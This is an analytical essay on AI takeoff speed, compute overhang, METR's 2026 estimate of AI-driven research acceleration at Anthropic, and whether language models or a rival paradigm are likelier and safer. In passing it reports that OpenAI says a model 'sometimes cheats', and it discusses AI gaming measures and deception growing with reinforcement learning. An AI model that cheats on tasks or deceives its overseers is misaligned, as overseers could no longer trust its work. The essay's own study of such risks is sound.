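*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a toy model from the 2023 debate over pausing AI, shows how much depends on these copies. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability is the sum of three logarithms: money invested in training, hardware efficiency (calculation per dollar) and software efficiency (another name for algorithmic efficiency). Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed threshold. Each input has a limited pool of possible improvement, and the overhang is whatever remains in the three pools at that moment. The maximum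 speed of takeoff is then:

Speed = sum over the three pools of (amount remaining × rate of use)

Because the threshold is fixed, the total amount remaining is fixed too. A developer who reaches the threshold by spending a thousand times more leaves an extra thousandfold of combined hardware and software improvement unused. Software has the most room for improvement, and AI researchers can use it fastest because better algorithms don't require new factories.

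The rate at which copies of an AI model do research grows with the fourth root of investment in training. A hundredfold increase in the training budget pays for a cluster that can run ten times as many copies of the finished model. Because the copies duplicate one another's ideas, ten times as many do only about 3.2 times as much research.

The model's main experiment makes investment grow three times as fast before takeoff:

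| Assumption about copies | Maximum speed, baseline | Maximum speed, faster investment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger clusters don't speed up software research | 25.5 | 28 |
| Larger clusters speed it up through more copies | 24 | 52 |

The units are factors of ten in effective compute per year, and according to the post, only the relative changes are meaningful. Faster investment raises the maximum speed by a tenth without the copies and more than doubles it with them. In both cases, arriving earlier *by spending more* makes takeoff faster, the opposite of what one would expect from OpenAI's argument.

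The effect of earlier arrival on takeoff speed depends on the assumptions. If investment would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway, spending earlier doesn't change the speed. If AI arrives early because of better algorithms, fewer software improvements remain to be found, so takeoff is slower. Pausing algorithmic research while budgets and chips keep growing could therefore backfire by leaving more of those improvements for later and making takeoff faster.

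The investment pool is also less fixed than in the model. A commenter noted that it grows with the world's production of AI chips, so spending early gives it less time to build up. This restores part of the overhang argument. The model also leaves out the human safety research that earlier arrival cuts short, so even if earlier arrival means a slower takeoff, it may not be safer.

The paper concludes that takeoff may be gentler in worlds where AI turns out to need only a modest training cluster, so learning that we live in such a world is a reason for some optimism. But it also concludes that building larger clusters to get AI sooner probably makes takeoff faster.

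### Whether delay builds up an overhang

A ban or a pause could delay AI's arrival, and the overhang argument is strongest if the restriction ends suddenly. AI Impacts points out that rapid progress afterward also requires developers to catch up to where they would have been without the restriction. They probably couldn't catch up completely, because they learn from each training run. A team should do better on a run of 10²⁸ operations if it did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

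Other technologies offer little support for a sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and the technology then leaped back toward its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. The record rose very quickly from 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it, but didn't quite regain the old trend.

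The post suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions all at once, and investors and researchers leave in the meantime. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars make up almost none of the jet engine market, but AI is a major customer for advanced chips, so stopping AI would slow chip development too. A commenter on AI Impacts replied that AI may be unusual because compute could be its main bottleneck and would keep getting cheaper during a pause. That could be right, and the historical search can't rule it out, but past cases are rare enough that a full catch-up needs an argument.

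Algorithmic improvements can accumulate as well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held through a two-year pause in large training runs, reaching the same performance afterward would take one eighth as much compute. However, Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this progress, and he lists overhangs as one of several possible harms. He still favors being able to restrain development when safety requires it.

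### The build-out since 2023

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had worried about a year earlier. This inconsistency gives reason to doubt that the argument ever guided OpenAI, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

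By 2026 compute was scarce, in that chips were not sitting idle. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reported that demand was growing faster than supply and that rental prices were climbing even for four-year-old chips. This supports the premise that developers can't scale up overnight, as do the delays described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait.

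However, a developer in the middle of a takeoff could stop serving some customers and use those chips for research. Epoch AI expected developers to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving training a larger share of the compute they had. The chip shortage of 2026 therefore limits growth in the total stock of chips much more than it limits how suddenly developers can reassign them.

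The build-out also means that an AI researcher arriving in 2027 would have far more hardware on which to run copies of itself than OpenAI envisaged in its 2023 argument. Second Thoughts put the doubling time of installed AI computing capacity at seven months, a rate that multiplies capacity more than a hundredfold in four years. Much of that capacity runs finished models, and OpenAI has designed a chip for that purpose, which it unveiled in June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026).

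An AI that arrived in 2027 would still have less hardware than one that arrived in 2030. Three more years at the same rate would multiply capacity about 35-fold, while it would only triple during a one-year takeoff that began in 2027. The build-out therefore supports the claim that waiting adds hardware when the delay is a few years, but supports it less for later dates. Second Thoughts expects AI to be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, after which capacity can't keep growing at the same rate. It also cites a forecast that AI will take 69% of memory-chip production in 2027. Taking all the rest would then increase AI's supply by less than half.

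### The sign of the timeline effect

Whether early arrival is more dangerous depends on the lost preparation and on the change in takeoff speed together:

Extra risk from early arrival = risk from lost preparation − (extra risk if takeoff is fast × increase in the chance of a fast takeoff from arriving late)

Suppose early arrival leaves five fewer years for preparation, which adds five percentage points of risk at the previous section's rough rate of one point a year, and that a fast takeoff is 20 points riskier than a slow one. Early arrival is then safer only if a fast takeoff is more than 25 points likelier with late arrival than with early arrival. The table shows three possibilities and, for each, the effect of news that raises the credence in early arrival from 30% to 63%, as in the earlier examples.

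| Chance of a fast takeoff | Extra risk from early arrival | Effect of the news on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points higher if AI arrives late | −3 points | −1.0 point |
| 20 points higher if AI arrives late | +1 point | +0.3 points |
| 15 points higher if AI arrives early | +8 points | +2.6 points |

The top row requires a strong overhang effect, and neither the record of other technologies nor the toy model gives much reason to expect one that large. The bottom row uses the 15-point difference from Davidson's figures for takeoffs of under a year, treating early arrival as a sign that AGI is easy to build. Capability news is usually evidence of this, so early arrival probably still increases the risk. The overhang argument is a reason to raise the risk estimate by less, especially when the news is about better algorithms and the expected date has moved by only a few years. It justifies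 lowering the estimate only for someone who thinks that waiting would make a fast takeoff much more likely, or that time during takeoff is far more valuable than time before it.

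## What fast progress says about takeoff speed

News about AI capabilities usually gives much clearer evidence that progress is fast than that it is accelerating. Suppose that superintelligence is six years away at the old pace of progress, and that the pace has just doubled. If the pace stays doubled, superintelligence arrives in three years. If it doubles again after each additional year's worth of old-pace progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and all six take just under a year, which would be an intelligence explosion. The two cases look identical for the first six months.

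The difference matters because takeoff speed determines how many chances people have to notice and correct errors. If each round of testing and fixing a new system takes three months and has a 40% chance of catching a given dangerous flaw, a six-month takeoff allows two rounds, and the flaw has a 36% chance of surviving both. A two-year takeoff allows eight rounds, which reduces that chance to below 2%. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of a slower takeoff, because checks often fail for the same reason. If no available test can detect half of all dangerous flaws, and the 40% chance applies only to the other half, a flaw has a 68% chance of surviving the six-month takeoff and a 51% chance of surviving the two-year one. A slow takeoff therefore helps most if the tests improve during it.

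### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff speed long before there was much data. In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before anybody built the most powerful systems, which would give safety researchers and governments some warning, though perhaps only a few years. Yudkowsky thought powerful AI could arrive in a world that earlier systems had changed much less.

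Such views are hard to test before takeoff happens, so Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an earlier event on which their forecasts differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of one solving the hardest problem, as quoted on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

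In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's description of the conditions: two 4.5-hour exam sessions, no internet or other tools, and proofs in ordinary language. The model solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, the one that would have counted for Christiano's 4% forecast.

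Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favors Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of at least 2. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's view about two-to-one odds. Christiano accepted this scoring when he recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which also implies a likelihood ratio of 2.

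The result did not settle the original dispute. Neither man had thought a gold medal likely, but an AI had reached the silver standard a year earlier, so the gold looks more like continued fast progress than a sudden jump. OpenAI said its method was not specific to mathematics, so the medal tells us more about AI in general than it otherwise would. Even so, it only shows how fast AI was improving in 2025, and an AI could have won it just as easily whether progress was going to stay fast and smooth or lead to an explosion.

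### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More direct evidence would show whether AI is speeding up its own development. The most detailed attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 after METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

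*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't try out the unreleased models or ask to, but did see their benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation hard to sustain.

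The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these variations fit the data about equally well.

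With models from all developers included, the estimated speedup falls to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would account for part of the apparent doubling, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

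METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

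If AI caused four-fifths of the extra 0.9, it accounts for a speedup factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts to 2027. The same calculation with the all-developer estimate gives about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. So the higher version of METR's estimate is a shock even to people who expected fast progress, while the all-developer version is roughly what Greenblatt had predicted.

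Outsiders can't easily choose between the two versions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

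The public is therefore relying largely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. One detail from the private evidence supports the public conclusion. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling its pace, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low.

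METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though it found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

A doubled pace of progress implies that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

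Her calculation starts from the fact that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress must then speed up by a factor of:

2 + (earlier growth from compute / earlier growth from algorithms)

If compute and algorithms contributed equally, the factor is 3. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because of doubts about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

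Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With experiment compute fixed, two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labor. She also allows for diminishing returns, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and after several months needs even more labor to keep up the new pace. She estimates that the total is about ten times the labor, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, but calls this figure very uncertain.

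Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and there is reason to discount it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in the spring Anthropic's researchers put the speedup from Mythos at 4 times, while Greenblatt thought 1.6 was closer to the truth. By Greenblatt's estimate, only a fifth of the claimed gain over normal speed was real. The same discount would reduce October's estimate to a speedup of about 3.2 times.

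The required labor depends heavily on the inputs. The table below leaves out the allowance for diminishing returns and assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally.

| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Labor needed if labor and compute matter equally | Labor needed if labor has 70% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2 times |
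| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 10 times |

With equal weights, 3.2 times the labor would produce an overall speedup of about 1.4, the same as METR's estimate for all developers. The match may be a coincidence, but it lets someone who distrusts both the staff polls and the Anthropic-only index give a consistent explanation of the evidence with a much smaller acceleration.

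Cotra argues that the speedup could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation could also be evidence that extra labor achieves little when experiment compute is scarce. If doubling the overall pace takes nine times the labor, quadrupling it takes 49 times the labor. On these assumptions, an explosion is possible only if AI's contribution to research labor keeps growing extremely fast.

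### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, analyzes takeoff speed as a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, which increases total research effort and makes AI more capable. For an intelligence explosion, this loop must keep accelerating even if the amount of compute stays fixed. METR's findings gave Davidson a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, because AI is already helping more than he had thought and is improving faster. He updated only moderately toward an explosion, and his update differed at each stage of the loop.

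He changed his mind most about the stage where capability turns into research labor. AI's supply of useful research labor had grown very quickly while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected that much extra labor to require a considerably bigger rise in capability.

Davidson changed his view only slightly on the stage from labor to effort. Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor achieves almost nothing by itself. It is little evidence for or against the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might be unable to discover them without bigger training runs.

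The last stage, from effort to capability, looked a little stronger than before, because some of the recent acceleration apparently came from progress being easier than expected rather than from more effort. Davidson points out that if progress really did speed up and AI didn't supply the labor, the same effort must be producing more capability, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. People who doubt that AI was responsible therefore have to raise their estimate of this last stage or find evidence of such growth.

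The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much each step of progress increases research labor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that superintelligence is six old-pace years away and the pace has doubled. Count each old-pace year of progress as one step, and assume that research effort rises with the square root of labor and that each step requires 1.5 times as much effort as the last. If each step quadruples labor, effort doubles, which exceeds the required increase. The pace then rises by a third with each step, and the six steps take about 1.6 years. If each step only doubles labor, effort rises by 41%, which falls short of the required 50%. The pace then slowly falls, and the six steps take 3.5 years. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if each step increases labor more than 2.25-fold, and nobody has measured the real quantities well enough to know whether AI research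 meets that condition.

Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", and says he is less bullish than Lifland and colleagues seem to be. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without an explosion.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Progress can also accelerate because of a new training method, without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

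If two straight lines are the right description, progress moved from one steady pace to another, which shortened timelines but gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising. But several accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI couldn't identify the growth rate precisely. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they could also explain some of the speedup at Anthropic. If progress was slow at the start of that period, later progress would look faster by comparison.

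In the spring, Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's work has since weakened the first and third explanations, because more models have stayed on the faster trend and compute growth did not speed up. Anthropic may still have been catching up, which would fit the lower figure for all developers.

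Epoch AI's fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. An intelligence explosion would require AI to be good at AI research, and people disagree about how much of that work can be checked automatically. Cindy Wu argued that most of it lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described an experiment he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better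 architectures did. The improvements in data came mainly from filtering it and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

Patel's examples make it plausible that AI can learn to improve results on a known measure, but they don't show that it can come up with a new method. AI could still speed up research greatly by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the important ideas. If people must still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, though, research labor can't become more than ten times as productive until AI takes over some of that tenth as well.

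### How far the estimate should move

Informed people still disagree about takeoff speed, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded a late-November discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the probability of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%. He meant a loop in which AI uses a roughly fixed stock of compute and data so well that a decade of progress might take six months. He didn't think the evidence justified a high probability. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He expected that fully automating AI research would probably speed up progress a great deal and so remove many of AI's remaining weaknesses.

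Both forecasts have a deadline, so they combine a view about timelines with a view about takeoff. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of automated AI research within three years, and a 60% chance that, if it happens, it leads to an explosion in that time. Their forecast would be 15%, which is within Erdil's range, even though their estimate for takeoff itself is four times as high. News that automation is coming sooner would raise their three-year forecast even if it had no bearing on the strength of the feedback loop.

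The effect on the overall risk depends on how much more probable METR's findings are if the loop is strong than if it is weak. A strong loop makes a doubling of pace likely at some point, but so do a new training method and a one-time gain from automating code. For someone who accepts METR's central estimate, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable, which would raise a 40% chance of a fast takeoff to 57%. If the risk is 30% for a fast takeoff and 10% for a slow one, as in an earlier example, their overall estimate rises by about 3.4 percentage points. Someone who prefers the all-developer figure might use a ratio of 1.3, which adds 1.3 points. Anyone who has already raised their estimate because of shorter timelines should add only the part of the increase they haven't already counted.

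Further measurements will help to distinguish the two cases. In the numerical example of Davidson's loop, progress a year from now would be about 3.6 times the old pace if the loop is strong, and about 1.9 times if it is weak. Even a measurement as imprecise as METR's could probably detect the difference. But with the strong loop, reaching superintelligence takes only 1.6 years in total, so more than half the time for correcting mistakes would have passed by then.

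## How progress shifts the odds between kinds of AI

Most news about AI capabilities is about language models. When they improve faster than expected, the first advanced AI becomes more likely to be a language model. Someone who thinks language models are safer than the alternatives then has a reason to lower their estimate of the risk, even though they now expect advanced AI sooner.

Suppose a person is 60% confident that the first transformative AI will be a language model. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it is and 30% if it comes from another paradigm, which gives an overall risk of 18%. A run of impressive releases then raises their confidence to 80%, and the overall risk falls to 14%. To justify a shift that large, the releases must be about 2.7 times as likely on the assumption that it will be a language model as on the assumption that it won't.

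However, fast progress also leaves less time for alignment work. If haste raises the risk from language models to 15%, the overall risk is back at 18%. Let p be the credence that language models get there first, r the risk if they do, and s the risk if something else does. If the news leaves s alone, then:

Change in risk = (p′ − p) × (r − s) + p′ × (r′ − r)

In the example, the first term is −4 points and the second is +4. The first term works like the earlier formula for arrival dates, so the news doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe for someone who doubts that language models are easier to align.

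### How long a rival has to appear

Part of this shift follows from timelines alone, because a rival paradigm has less time to appear if language models are close to the finish. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a rival using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He also gives it a 25% chance of coming within three. Both figures fit the formula:

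Probability of no new paradigm within t years = 9 / (9 + t)

Suppose language models are certain to reach advanced AI eventually, and a new paradigm would get there as soon as somebody discovered it. Language models then have a 60% chance of getting there first if they need six more years, and an 80% chance if they need two and a quarter. The shorter timeline therefore accounts for the whole shift in the example, without anyone learning anything about the alternatives.

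A new paradigm would probably need some development too. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander points out that developers spent most of that time scaling up and already have the compute to scale up a successor. If development took two years, the chance that language models win would rise from 69% to 97%.

Alexander also argues that the leading developers won't gamble on a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. Some of their former staff are already pursuing one. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese news report, Jerry Tworek, once among OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, now thinks it has not led to AGI and is working on a next-generation architecture.

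### Byrnes's case for a different winner

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects the most dangerous systems to use an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. He thinks they will have more in common with MuZero, a program that mastered board games through reinforcement learning, than with language models.

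Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough for the genome to specify and has hardly changed since the Pleistocene, yet people with that design invented language, science and industry without anyone to teach them. He infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm can go far beyond its training, and that language models lack such an algorithm.

Byrnes also expects little warning. A new paradigm would attract little attention or money until it could do something that language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished. He guesses that going from its first clearly impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build it, and governments would gain little by watching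 big data centers. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but isn't confident about that range.

For someone who agrees with Byrnes, good news about language models hardly changes their estimate of the risk. A person who gave language models a 5% chance of winning would raise that to only about 12% on the same evidence that led the other person to go from 60% to 80%. With the same conditional risks, their estimate of the overall risk falls by 1.5 percentage points.

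Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, argued that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come before the full one, and that developers would probably use language models as a component of it. Both would make the transition more gradual. Another reader reasoned that evolution must have found the brain's algorithm through many small steps, each useful, so partial versions of the algorithm must also work. But engineers copying a finished design may not find those steps in the same order. Someone else pointed out that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in.

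The record of AI so far somewhat favors Greenblatt. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer. But most of that evidence comes from progress within deep learning, and Byrnes is talking about leaving the present paradigm.

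### What the results of 2026 change

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to show that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward for finding it. In November 2026, AI helped prove the hypothesis. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, sees the result as the start of a significant change, according to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other AI achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

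These results should greatly reduce anyone's confidence that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view. He clarified in June 2026 that he doesn't expect language models to stop improving. He compares them to chess engines, which get better every year and will never take over the world. In his view, they may become superb at some things and stay bad at others that matter more, so a superb proof is not very surprising.

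In a discussion of his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes proposed a thought experiment that would distinguish the two views. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks today's models could not build up new sciences and technologies there the way humanity did.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a much smaller test, in which AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are weak evidence, and newer models may do better. If such a failure is one and a half times as probable if language models are not going to win as it is if they are, it lowers the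 80% credence that they will win to 73% and raises the risk from 14% to about 15.5%.

A credence between 70% and 80% therefore seems reasonable for someone who began the year near 60%. Going much higher would require evidence that rival paradigms are far off, which success with language models doesn't provide. The chance of a major new paradigm within three years is 25% by Alexander's rule, whether or not a language model has just proved a theorem. Language models could also stall. Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm might reach its limits by the end of the decade.

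### Drift within the paradigm

The systems called language models have also changed. The early ones only predicted text. Developers then added training on human ratings of their answers, and later heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming. They now also run models in teams. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes an "ultra mode" in which the model delegates work it would otherwise do alone. According to the headline, OpenAI also says the model sometimes cheats.

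Drift within a paradigm happens when the name stays the same but the features behind an earlier safety judgment fade. For example, someone who put the risk from language models at 10% in 2022 was judging systems that got nearly all their ability from imitating human writing.

Byrnes gives a rough, partly invented example of how much imitation still contributed in 2025. Before training, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, text prediction supplies about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes warns that text prediction may stop supplying most of the improvement as reinforcement learning grows, and that people should then worry more about deception.

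In his 2026 essay he turned the point into a dilemma. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they won't get far beyond human knowledge, and another paradigm will reach superintelligence. If developers change the models so that they can go further, the changes will remove what made them safe. Either way, the 10% in the example would apply to a future that never happens.

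A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a model might keep humanlike goals even while learning from the consequences of its actions, because it began by imitating humans. Byrnes replied that the influence of human text would fade if the model learned independently for long enough. Nobody has run a model long enough to find out, but his dilemma depends on the strong assumption that this influence would fade nearly completely.

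Even moderate drift can cancel most of the good news. In the table below, language models again start with an average risk of 10%, but now come in two kinds. The surprising progress comes mainly from reinforcement learning, so it mostly favors the riskier kind.

| What reaches advanced AI first | Risk | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that mostly imitate | 7.5% | 40% | 10% |
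| Language models shaped mainly by reinforcement learning | 15% | 20% | 70% |
| Another paradigm | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Credence in language models still rises from 60% to 80%, but their average risk also rises, from 10% to about 14%, so the overall risk falls only from 18% to 17.3%. The risk within each row is unchanged, and none of the change in overall risk comes from haste.

### Language models that invent their successor

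Language models could get there first, cause no catastrophe and still not be the last paradigm. Byrnes argues that if they did become AGI, they would go on to invent the more dangerous kind, unless they turned out to be wiser and better at cooperating than people are. Any safety advantage would then be temporary. In the example, let u be the risk from the successor, provided that the language models themselves have done no lasting harm. Then:

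Risk if language models are first = 10% + 90% × u

The table shows how the overall risk changes when the credence in language models rises from 60% to 80%, assuming the 30% for other paradigms already includes whatever follows them.

| Risk from the successor | Risk if language models are first | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| 10% | 19% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
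| 30% | 37% | 34.2% | 35.6% |

The news lowers the overall risk only if the successor's risk is below about 22%. In the bottom row, people face the danger of language models and then the full danger of the other paradigm, which is worse than going straight to the other paradigm. The route through language models is safer only if they cut the successor's risk by more than a quarter, for example by doing alignment work on it or by helping people agree not to build it.

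So far there is more evidence that language models can improve language models than that they can invent a different kind of AI to replace them. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Neither kind of work requires a new paradigm, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at research much less ambitious than inventing one.

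Byrnes expects people to find the next paradigm, using language models as tools. In that case, language models wouldn't make it arrive much sooner, but they probably wouldn't do much of its alignment work either. If they become good enough to find the next paradigm and to work out how to align it, the result depends on which they do first. Developers who can run thousands of AI researchers can try many unlikely ideas at once, so Alexander's reason for expecting developers to stay with language models would no longer hold.

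## Whether language models are easier to align

In the last section's example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if language models reached advanced AI first and 30% if another paradigm did. The success of language models is good news only if much of that difference is real.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that language models looked easier to align than the systems researchers had expected. A few years earlier, the likeliest route to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. Those agents would have known how to win and survive but almost nothing about what people value. Language models learn a lot about what people value before anyone tries to align them. Optimists also point out that these models follow instructions in plain language and reason in readable words, that training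 can shape their character, and that they have arrived gradually enough for people to study them.

The discount depends on how dangerous language models are compared with the alternative, so a fault in language models reduces the discount only if the alternative would have that fault less badly. Byrnes expects the alternative to rely even more on reinforcement learning, so it would probably share any problem that reinforcement learning causes.

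### Knowing what people value

People have written a great deal about what they want, what they regret and what they think others should do. A model can't predict that text well without learning to predict moral judgments. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that values shared by nearly everyone in a society can't be very complicated, so a model should learn them well before it could learn how to take over the world. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

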